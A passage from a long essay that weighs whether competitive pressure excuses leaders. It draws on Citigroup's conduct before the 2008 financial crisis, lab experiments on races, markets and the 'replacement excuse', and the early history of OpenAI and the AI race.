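Commission staff questioned Prince in March 2010, and he was legally required to answer truthfully. In the FCIC's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), he says no large bank could stop making the buyout loans on its own. He also says that if he had called his rivals to propose that they all stop, lawyers would have told him he was risking jail. At a public hearing the next month, he said Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Credit Writedowns' *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*. He compared a securities business to a baseball team whose players can leave whenever they like. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, compared Prince to a lemming.

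Prince had also asked officials to restrain all the banks together. At a dinner for bank chiefs at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 26 June 2007, he asked whether officials could "order us not to take all these risks", according to the memoirs of Henry Paulson, then the Treasury secretary. When the Commission's interviewer read him the passage, Prince confirmed that he had said this in substance, though he could not vouch for the date. He added that he had meant lending to private equity firms, and that regulators should act because the banks could not stop individually or agree to stop.

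Paulson's account is probably true, since he had no obvious reason to invent something that helps Prince. But both men gave their accounts after the crash, and neither makes clear how hard Prince pressed the point. Two weeks after asking for restraint in private at the dinner, Prince denied in the Financial Times interview that Citigroup was pulling back, as Time noted that day.

Timothy Geithner, who had organised the dinner as head of the New York Fed, later told the Commission that regulators had not done enough with their authority to contain the risks at Citigroup. The request had gone to people who could have acted on it. Prince's behaviour can still deserve criticism, but officials were also responsible for missing a chance at the dinner to reduce the risk. Heads of AI companies made similar requests for common restraint in 2026.

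### Pressure as an excuse in law and ethics

A banker who pleads competitive pressure can accept that he did harm, unlike a scientist who uses the replaceability argument, that someone else would have built the bomb, to deny that he made anything worse. The banker can still ask people not to blame him, on the grounds that he would have lost too much by refusing.

Competitive pressure excuses Citigroup's chief executive only if he faced a real threat, had no reasonable alternative, and did harm that was not out of proportion to the loss he avoided. Without the last condition, a shopkeeper could be excused for poisoning his customers to save his shop.

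Courts have faced similar questions when defendants claim duress. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, duress excuses someone who was coerced by unlawful force, or the threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Anyone who recklessly put himself in a position where such threats were likely loses the defence. English law requires a threat of death or serious injury, and even that does not excuse murder.

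Prince didn't need a defence of duress for the buyout loans, which were legal, and losing customers would not have counted as duress anyway. A chief executive who follows his rivals usually acts out of calculation rather than terror. His position is closer to the related defence of necessity, which covers someone who, like Aristotle's captain, does a lesser harm to prevent a greater one.

Ethics can be more lenient than criminal law because blame comes in degrees. We might blame an employee less for keeping quiet about a fault if he would have lost his house by speaking up. But his employer could not use the same excuse merely because a recall would reduce profits.

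### Testing Prince's case

Citigroup did face some real pressure. Its bankers could move to rivals, and a bank that left the buyout business might have struggled to return. Still, the losses Prince described fell well short of ruin, and few firms could better afford to give up some business. He told the Commission that the first half of 2007 had been the best six months in the company's 200-year history, and that its annual revenue was between $80 billion and $100 billion.

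In 2005 regulators barred Citigroup from large acquisitions until it improved its compliance and risk management, a restriction its rivals did not face. The ban was lifted in 2006. Citigroup remained profitable throughout, which shows that it could give up one route to growth for a while. This does not prove that it could have left the buyout market, because buying companies is different from lending to them. The OCC (2008), a federal bank regulator, told Citigroup in a letter that its attention to risk "gave way to business expansion and profits" after the ban ended.

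Prince could also have tightened terms on the worst loans, lent less, or kept more capital against losses without stopping altogether. He was right to worry about a private agreement among the banks, which could have broken competition law. But American law allows competitors to lobby the government together, so bank chiefs could have openly asked for a rule. Prince's question at the dinner counts in his favour, since many leaders do not ask.

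Prince's excuse is strongest when we weigh the pressure he faced against the harm the loans could do. The buyout loans were mainly bad for the banks that made them, and the borrowers were sophisticated firms that had bargained hard. A chief executive who accepts poor terms to keep his staff may be making a business mistake without seriously wronging anyone. That changes if the loans could help bring down a bank that taxpayers would have to save, because people who had no say in the lending would then bear some of the loss.

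The excuse of competitive pressure fails when applied to mortgages. By the time the Commission reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure. No loss of market share could justify knowingly contributing to harm on that scale. Prince did not claim that it could, but said he had not known about Citigroup's large CDO holdings in the summer of 2007, and that nothing about them at the time would have led anyone to expect a big loss.

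Ignorance and competitive pressure are hard to combine as excuses, because a leader cannot have felt forced to keep a position he did not know his bank held. If he did not know, the question is whether he should have. To his credit, Prince made the chief risk officer independent of the business units when he became chief executive. But he told the Commission that a $40 billion position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have "excited my attention". Richard Bowen, who supervised checks on the mortgages Citigroup bought, had repeatedly warned executives about the quality of those loans.

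The rule about people who walk into duress also weakens Citigroup's excuse. Wilmarth describes how Citigroup was formed in 1998 by a merger that relied on a temporary legal exemption, and how the bank then led lobbying for the 1999 law that made the combination permanent. Prince was its general counsel or co-general counsel in those years, not yet its chief executive, but a company that helps remove restraints has a weaker claim to be a victim of the competition that follows.

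Citigroup also put competitive pressure on others. In 2005 Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, was deciding whether to keep its standards or follow the market into riskier loans. Its head of single-family lending warned that keeping them would mean lower earnings and a smaller market share. Executives from Citibank, part of Citigroup, told Fannie Mae's board that keeping its standards was not an option. Citibank was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie Mae. Over the next two years, it more than tripled its sales to Fannie Mae of loans that initially required only interest payments.

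### Heath's rules for competitors

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition normally leads them to supply what people want at a low price. His market-failures approach uses this reason to decide what firms may do under competition. A baker may take customers from the baker next door by making better bread, for example, even though the neighbour loses money.

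That justification does not apply when a firm profits from a market failure. Heath says that firms should minimise the harm they do to outsiders, reduce the advantage they get from knowing more than their customers, and not oppose regulation meant to correct market imperfections. These duties apply even where the law does not require them. If the baker saves money by dumping waste in a river, he profits by harming other people, which is wrong even if a rival does the same.

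The approach treats Prince's two businesses differently. A buyout loan on bad terms to a well-informed private equity firm is not in itself an abuse of the market. Mortgage securities were different because the sellers often knew more than the buyers. The FCIC's *Conclusions of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* reports that major financial institutions knew many of the loans they sampled did not meet the institutions' own standards, but sold the resulting securities anyway, and that many prospectuses did not disclose this. On Heath's account, competition does not justify a bank in doing this, no matter how many other banks do it.

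Restraint can still ruin a firm. If one of Alexander's fish farmers went bankrupt because he alone paid for a filter, the others might take his customers and the lake would be no cleaner. Heath accepts that what rivals do can affect what we reasonably ask of a firm, and his approach need not require a firm to ruin itself for no benefit. The firm still has a duty to seek a rule that would bind its rivals too, and it certainly may not lobby against one.

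American banks failed even that lighter test. When regulators drafted guidance on risky mortgages in 2005, the American Bankers Association complained that they had overstated the risk. The regulators also worried that tighter rules for some lenders would favour others they did not supervise. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to a regulator that it had described in a briefing paper as less intrusive. A firm's request for common restraint means little if its trade association is fighting that restraint, or if the firm can choose a supervisor who will not apply it.

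Critics of Heath point out that real markets are full of failures, so his rules could forbid a great deal of ordinary business. Efficiency also isn't all that matters, since an efficient market can still leave workers or borrowers badly off. But these objections don't excuse a bank that knowingly sold defective loans, which most other accounts of business ethics would also condemn.

### Banks under the same pressure

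If competition had left bank leaders no choice, similar banks should have acted much alike. Banks hired a company called Clayton to check mortgages before packaging them for sale, and Clayton recorded how often the banks overruled it. Its findings for January 2006 to June 2007 follow.

| Bank | Share of mortgages Clayton rejected | Share of those rejected that the bank accepted anyway |
|---|---|---|
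| Citigroup | 42% | 31% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% |
| JPMorgan | 27% | 51% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% |
| All banks in the sample | 28% | 39% |

Banks that hired the same loan checker at the same time overruled its rejections at quite different rates. A bank with a low rate was not necessarily more careful. Moody's, a rating agency, pointed out that a bank with very strict standards could overrule many rejections and still end up with safer loans than a lax bank that overruled none.

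The banks differed more in which securities they kept. The FCIC found that the greatest CDO losses fell on big arrangers such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, and on the companies that insured these securities. Merrill's top managers were surprised to learn that the bank held $55 billion of the supposedly safest mortgage-related securities. JPMorgan, which competed with Citigroup in most of the same markets, largely stayed out of the CDO business. In *Fool's Gold* (2009), Gillian Tett describes how JPMorgan's bankers studied it and could not see how rivals made enough money to justify the risk.

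By August 2008, Bloomberg had counted about $55 billion in write-downs and credit losses at Citigroup, $52 billion at Merrill and $44 billion at UBS, compared with $14 billion at JPMorgan. In 2008 Citigroup lost $27.7 billion, while JPMorgan earned $5.6 billion. JPMorgan had accepted slower growth in a fashionable business, and it survived the boom without being overtaken by competitors or acquired.

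JPMorgan's leaders made a different choice under much the same pressure, so competition cannot fully explain what happened at Citigroup. JPMorgan's restraint protected its own shareholders, but other firms went on making CDOs without it. The bank was not especially virtuous, as its treatment of Clayton's rejections suggests, and it also took government money in 2008.

The critics' case is weaker for buyout lending. Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, HSBC, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch all helped finance the takeover of First Data, one of the largest deals of the boom, and JPMorgan was also a major buyout lender. Prince may have been right that no leading bank could easily stay out of that business. Most of the evidence that leaders were free to choose comes from mortgages, for which he did not use competition as an excuse.

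### What the Commission concluded

The Commission blamed both individuals and the system. It found that the crisis was avoidable and that people in finance and government had ignored warnings. It said that a crisis of that size could not be "the work of a few bad actors", but that not everyone was at fault, because many firms and individuals had avoided the excesses. It placed "special responsibility" on public leaders, regulators and the chief executives of failed companies, who had sought and accepted positions of great responsibility.

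The Commission criticized the system just as severely. It found that pay rewarded short-term gains and that regulators trusted banks to police themselves. It rejected the claim that regulators had lacked power, and gave Citigroup as an example of a bank they could have restrained. It also found that financial companies had helped to weaken the rules. By this account, people who later said the system had left them no choice had helped to create it.

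The Commission's summary of the failure of leadership, that nobody had said "no", is unfair to some people lower down. Bowen had warned Citigroup. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's smaller counterpart, dismissed its chief risk officer, David Andrukonis, partly because he was concerned about looser lending standards. The chief executive who fired him later admitted that Andrukonis had foreseen the market better than most. People inside these firms could object, but they needed leaders who would act on their objections.

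Only six of the ten commissioners supported the report. In one of two dissents, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas argued that an explanation should focus on causes common to America and Europe, since European banks had failed in similar ways, often under stricter regulation. That is a good objection to blaming American rules alone, but it does not show that leaders were blameless, because banks in the same country fared very differently.

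### Why so few bankers faced charges

Jesse Eisinger, a ProPublica journalist, wrote in 2014 that only one top banker had been jailed over the crisis, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse. Serageldin had pleaded guilty to hiding losses on mortgage securities and was sentenced to 30 months. A jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009. By contrast, more than 800 bank officials went to jail after hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s.

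According to the SEC (2010), the American securities regulator, Citigroup told investors in 2007 that its investment arm had $13 billion or less of subprime exposure when it had over $50 billion. The bank paid $75 million to settle the civil case. Its former finance chief paid $100,000 and its former head of investor relations paid $80,000, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The SEC did not charge Prince. City A.M.'s *Citi pays SEC $75m to clear subprime case* described the two former executives as among the few people to face charges.

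One explanation is that most of what the bankers did was not a crime. Prosecutors must usually prove intent to deceive, and a banker who loses his own money probably believed what he was selling. Prince told the Commission that most of his net worth had disappeared. The SEC's case shows how hard intent is to prove. Internal documents at Citigroup had included the missing $40 billion since April 2007 but described it as carrying little risk of default. A jury could take that as evidence of concealment or of honest misjudgement.

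Others think that prosecutors did not try hard enough. The Commission voted 6–0 to refer to the Justice Department the question of what Citigroup's top executives, including Prince and his adviser Robert Rubin, had hidden, according to Naked Capitalism's *Former Citi Vice Chairman Robert Rubin, Target of DoJ Investigation* (2016). No charges followed. William Black, who had helped regulate savings banks, complained in New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015) that the Commission itself had failed to follow up sworn testimony about widespread mortgage fraud. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, argued in 2014 that proving intent was less of an obstacle than prosecutors claimed, because courts can convict people who deliberately avoid learning the truth. He thought the government had fallen into the habit of settling with companies instead of building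 cases against individuals.

In 2013 Eric Holder, then attorney general, offered another reason for the lack of prosecutions. He told senators that some banks had become so large that charging them might damage the economy, though he later backed away from the remark. That concern would explain only why prosecutors spared the banks. Charging an executive need not bring down his bank, because someone else can do his job. If the replaceability argument is right about chief executives, it removes one of the main reasons for not prosecuting them.

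The division of work inside large banks may explain more. Traders held the positions, risk managers assessed them, lawyers and finance staff drafted the disclosures, and the chief executive could say that nobody had told him. This form of the problem of many hands troubles prosecutors most, because each defendant can say he didn't know some part of what happened. Britain later tried to address this by making named senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank.

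## Experiments that put people in races and markets

JPMorgan and Citigroup behaved differently under similar pressure, but they also had different managers, histories and customers, so comparing them cannot show how much the pressure mattered. In an experiment, researchers can put people in the same situation, change one rule and count how many behave differently. Economists have done this with races, markets and groups in which no single person decides the outcome.

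### A race between two imaginary companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to the AI race, described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and told each to act for a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe moves them one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players don't know when it will end. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, and players who tie split the prize. Unsafe also earns more in each round. If both play Safe, each gets 1 unit, and if both play Unsafe, each gets 2. If only one plays Unsafe, that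 player gets 2.4 and the other gets 0.6.

A winner who played Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

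These rules make a single Unsafe move tempting. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, its expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 units each. If one of them plays Unsafe once, he wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 units after allowing for the 10 per cent chance of a setback, while his rival gets 8.6. If each plays Unsafe once, they tie and can expect 54 each. The choice between playing Unsafe once and never playing it is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

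But players can respond to each other, and a rival who copies an Unsafe move catches up one round later. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in a model of the game. At the 90 per cent maximum, the only stable outcome was for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so they would play Safe in every round.

Real players took far more risk than that. They chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and 55.8 per cent of the time when it was 60 per cent. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the higher risk would make players more careful, but it did not. They had also predicted that players' general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would affect how they played, but the data did not support this either.

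The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time. That figure is weak evidence about how people behave in dangerous races, because at such a low risk two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, more than two thirds of the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

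### What the players responded to

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the players' choices. Such exploratory analysis is useful for finding ideas to test, but it is more likely to pick up patterns that arose by chance. Their fullest statistical model gives these results:

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of playing Unsafe multiplied by | A 50% chance of Unsafe becomes |
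|---|---|---|---|
| The rival played Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 65% |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 | 55% |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 43% |

The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds by *e* to the power 0.607, or about 1.83. This applies to a player who had just played Safe and whose position in the race was average.

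Both sides of the argument about AI leaders can use these results. Supporters of the systemic view can point out that the rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice, while the player's own taste for risk did not predict it. Supporters of the individual view can note that players who chose Unsafe in the first round, when they had no rival move to react to, were more likely to choose it again later.

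Neither reading is firmly established. The first-round result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a player may open with Unsafe because he fears that his rival will. The effect of the rival's last move is smaller in the model the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. Its coefficient in that model is 0.282, which multiplies the odds by 1.33 and narrowly misses significance.

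The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Being ahead was associated with safer play only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the association disappeared and may even have reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against treating any of these associations as causal.

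A more basic limit of the design is that every participant faced a rival. Without a comparison group developing the technology alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. A setback also hurt only the winner's own earnings, whereas the head of an AI company might expose bystanders to danger. People might be more careful with other people's lives than with their own £2, or less careful, and the experiment did not test which.

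### Markets and mice

An earlier experiment compared people in a market with people deciding alone, and put a third party at risk. In *Morals and Markets*, published in *Science* in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy but left over from research, and laboratories would normally have killed them, so each refusal saved a mouse.

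Of the people who decided alone, 45.9 per cent took €10 and let the mouse die. Other participants were buyers or sellers, who bargained over how to divide a sum of money. Each seller held a mouse, which died if the seller made a deal. In the largest market, which had nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent of sellers let their mouse die for €10 or less, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*. Willingness to kill was also substantially higher when one buyer faced one seller than when people decided alone, according to Falk and Szech's abstract in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013).

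Some people refused throughout. *Markets Tempt* quotes passages from the paper showing that 24.1 per cent of traders in the large market never made a deal. When people decided alone and could name their price, 27.1 per cent would not give up the mouse even for €50.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called the claim unfounded and argued that the results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, replicated the main result but noted that the traders had made decisions over several rounds, while the people deciding alone had decided only once. They ran additional versions that separated the effect of the market from that of repetition, and concluded that repetition, rather than the market, had caused the difference.

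This weakens the case that competition corrupts people. It is not very reassuring about AI companies, though, because their leaders face similar decisions each time they train or release a model. If repeating such decisions makes people less scrupulous, that could happen even in a company with no serious rival.

### Groups in which nobody feels decisive

The replaceability argument depends on a belief that the harm will happen anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how this belief affects people by varying how likely a participant's choice was to change the outcome. They ran the experiment in Bonn with 252 people, mainly students, who all watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber before making their choice.

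In one condition, each person decided alone whether to take €10 and have a mouse killed. In the other, each member of a group of eight decided whether to take €10, with everyone choosing at the same time and without talking. If even one person took the money, all eight of the group's mice would be killed.

Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If the groups had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. The effect on the mice was much greater. Slightly fewer than half the mice died when people decided alone, but all of them died in the groups, because every group had at least one member who took the money.

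Falk and colleagues explain the result with a calculation. Suppose a participant would pay up to *M* euros to save the eight mice, and believes there is a probability *p* that the other seven participants will all refuse. Refusing costs him €10 and saves the mice with probability *p*. If he cares only about results, he should refuse only when *pM* is greater than 10. If he decides alone, *p* is 1, so he refuses if the mice are worth more than €10 to him. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the others will all refuse, he refuses only if the mice are worth more than €100 to him.

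The participants' beliefs fit this account. Those who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. From their answers, Falk and colleagues estimate that only about 9 per cent would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone. The estimate assumes that how much people cared about the mice was unrelated to what they expected others to do. That may be false, since a person willing to take the money might assume that others would take it too.

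Of those who thought they had no chance of changing the outcome, 17.9 per cent still refused the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that these people were following a moral rule regardless of what others did.

The result held when the researchers replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 and gave up a €15 donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a €120 donation, 58.3 per cent kept the money. When participants chose a second time, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. This counts against the idea that repetition by itself erodes morals, although participants repeated the choice only once.

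In another version, the eight members chose one after another, knowing what those before them had done. Of the 30 people who went first, 17 gave up the money to protect the donation, but it survived in only two of their groups. After seeing this, most of those who went first in the second round took the money. The first movers who gave up the money are the closest parallel in the experiments to a company that holds back in the hope that others will follow. They had overestimated the chance that others would follow, and many stopped trying after one failure.

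Once somebody had destroyed the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took their €10. It would be unfair to count this as moral decline, because the children had already lost the money for good and a refusal would have helped no one. This is one of the rare cases where people who claim to make no difference are right and know it.

### When people use the excuse

Economists call the replaceability argument the replacement excuse. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) tested whether the possibility of being replaced makes people more selfish. Participants could turn down a profitable but selfish action for ethical reasons, knowing that a competitor might take it instead.

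In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Bartling and Özdemir reported that participants did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could step in. In 2023, Bartling and Özdemir were more cautious, writing only that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

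Other researchers have found that norms do not help much. Ziegler, Romagnoli and colleagues studied markets in which each person could trade many units, so anyone who held back left more business for the others. According to a University of Bologna seminar abstract, morals eroded completely in these markets, mainly because of the replacement excuse (that someone else would make the trade anyway), and changes in social norms did not explain the erosion. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, found that people in these markets agreed with a norm against such behaviour but did not follow it.

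Danzer and Holzmann tested whether hearing the excuse that harm will happen anyway changes people's choices. They asked 2,369 Germans to choose between cheaper products and ones that caused less carbon pollution, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. The choices had real consequences for a few randomly selected participants, either money for themselves or a donation towards cutting emissions. Some participants read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat if they did not. In preliminary results, those who read such statements made more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing. They also thought selfish choices were more common and more socially acceptable.

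If that result holds up, it gives some support to Jonathan Glover's worry about using the replaceability argument in public.

The evidence that replaceability changes conduct is stronger than the evidence that competition does. Falk and colleagues varied how much each person's choice affected the outcome, and people chose more selfishly when it had less effect, both with mice and with donations. The effect of markets may have come from repetition, and the AI race experiment had no comparison group without a competitor. But about four in ten participants in the groups of eight still refused the money, so replaceability did not leave people without a choice.

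### From changing conduct to excusing it

Even if future experiments showed beyond doubt that competition makes people take more risks with other people's lives, it would not follow that those people are blameless. That conclusion also requires a premise about which kinds of pressure excuse the conduct they cause.

The premise that people are not to blame for doing what most others would do in their place gives strange results in the mouse experiment. A participant who took the money alone would be to blame because only 46 per cent did so, while one who took it in a group would be innocent because 58.6 per cent did. If a few people changed their minds, the majority could shift and, with it, everyone's guilt. What most people do can affect how harshly we judge someone, since it is unreasonable to expect heroism, but a common wrong such as speeding is still wrong.

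Another premise, that pressure excuses people when it takes away their ability to choose, is plausible, but these experiments do not show that anyone lost that ability. The participants understood the rules, knew the consequences and could refuse. Explaining someone's behaviour by his situation does not show that he had no control over it, since good behaviour has causes too.

The premise that best fits ordinary moral thinking, and that applied to Charles Prince at Citigroup, is that pressure excuses a person when resisting would require too great a sacrifice, given the harm at stake. The experiments offer leaders little support for this excuse, because refusing cost the participants €10 or a share of a £2 prize. A leader who wants to use this premise has to show what he himself would have lost, which he can't do with an average from a laboratory in Bonn.

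We also can't infer from some participants refusing the money that the others deserve blame. Someone might reasonably think that a mouse's life matters less than what he could do with €10, and a player in the online race risked mostly his own winnings. We need a moral argument to either blame or excuse them.

Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, thought he was replaceable but did not treat that as an excuse for helping to hide the energy company's losses before it collapsed in 2001. In a passage that Falk and colleagues quote, he later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

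The experiments bear on where pressure might reduce risk. Falk and colleagues recommend that organisations make individual members responsible for particular decisions, so that fewer people can tell themselves that their choice does not matter. They did not test this. If it works, someone who accepts that a group's structure causes much of the harm could, for that reason, want to hold individuals to account.

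### Why chief executives may behave differently

The students in Bonn and the online participants, who earned a few pounds, were in a very different position from the people who run AI companies. Participants decided within minutes, could not talk to one another and could not change the rules. In the mouse experiment, Falk and colleagues handed out the money in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know who had taken it. Heads of AI companies have months to think, staff to investigate what rivals are doing, and access to those rivals and to governments. The public also knows who they are. These differences should make restraint easier for them than it was for the participants.

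A chief executive's choice is also more likely to decide the outcome. In a group of eight strangers, almost nobody's choice mattered, but a company's decision to delay a model can change what its rivals do. If people behave better when they think their choice counts, leaders ought to behave better than the students did. However, a leader who is convinced that the race will go on without him may feel as powerless as a member of the group.

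Other differences suggest that AI companies would take more risk than the participants did. A leader could gain or lose a fortune and his position, so he may feel more pressure than someone playing for £2. Large companies also divide decisions among executives, boards and investors, which lets each of them feel less responsible.

Chief executives are also not a random sample of people. Researchers assigned participants to a race or a market, while the founders of AI companies chose to enter one, and people who dislike taking such risks may have stayed out or left. Romagnoli and her colleagues describe how the least moral trader determines the amount of trade in a market where each person can trade many units. If the AI race works the same way, its speed may depend more on the character of the few people most willing to take the risk than on how an average person responds to pressure.

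## OpenAI from its founding to the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2015, Sam Altman and Elon Musk discussed whether to enter the AI race. Some of that discussion survives in emails that became public through Musk's later lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in chronological order. The two sides released these emails to win an argument in court, so there may be others that give a different impression. But the early ones show what the founders thought before they had a company to defend.

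### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December.

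In his two sentences, Altman argues that AI will arrive whoever builds it, and that it will be worse if Google builds it. George's colleague combines the same two defences in Bernard Williams's story about the chemist. Even if AI is coming regardless, one more laboratory can change how soon it arrives and how many competitors are hurrying when it does. In the early emails, nobody asks whether a well-funded rival would make Google go faster.

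The founders did think about safety. Altman promised to support regulation "aggressively". In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI later published, he said the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

OpenAI was competing with other AI companies before it launched. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers. Musk had already insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors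 than to underestimate them. William Saunders later warned people in a race against overestimating their competitors.

By July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was arguing that the laboratory needed the best AI results every year in order to build safe AGI. He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The same month Musk sent his colleagues a news story about China's plans for AI and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed, and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. OpenAI's founders were adding China as a rival while keeping Google, whereas General Groves of the Manhattan Project had replaced Germany with the Soviet Union.

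### How the race grew

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control of it or fold it into Tesla. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough.

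In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, describes a pattern of people worried about AI safety founding new laboratories. DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. OpenAI set out to be safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic set out to be safer than OpenAI. Musk, who had spoken of his terror of AI since 2012, founded xAI in 2023. Each founder may have been sincere, but the number of leading laboratories grew from one to four.

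OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a conversational system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. In December, Google executives told staff that a company of its size had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. But managers had also declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. In April it merged its two AI laboratories. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told The Verge in February that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. He presented Microsoft as a source of competitive pressure, whereas Charles Prince, when he said Citigroup had to dance while the music was playing, had described the pressure as coming from outside.

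It is hard to say how much of this OpenAI caused. Google had the technology, and some company would probably have released a popular chatbot within a year or two. OpenAI's staff saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview and did not expect the response it got. Still, at least two companies, Google and Anthropic, had comparable systems and were holding them back when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to avoid adding to the excitement. Both companies entered the market within months, so OpenAI, which Altman had proposed because AI was coming anyway, at the least made it come sooner.

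### The lawsuit that did not settle the question

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He had given OpenAI about $38 million. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of a restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025.

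On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland found, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, and that summer IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) still described the appeal as promised. So no court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its founding purpose.

Musk's lawsuit was a flawed attempt to hold a leader to account because he owned a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and if Musk had won, the penalty would have helped xAI in the race. His competing interest gave the public a reason to discount his accusation, though it doesn't make the accusation false.

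IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied at trial that it had ever agreed to remain purely a non-profit, and that its executives said it had to change to survive in a fast-moving and extremely expensive industry.

### The prior-fault argument

Suppose a driver runs over a pedestrian because he is too drunk to brake in time. Nobody accepts his inability to stop at that moment as an excuse, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving home. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, on the ground that the offender had been free not to get drunk.

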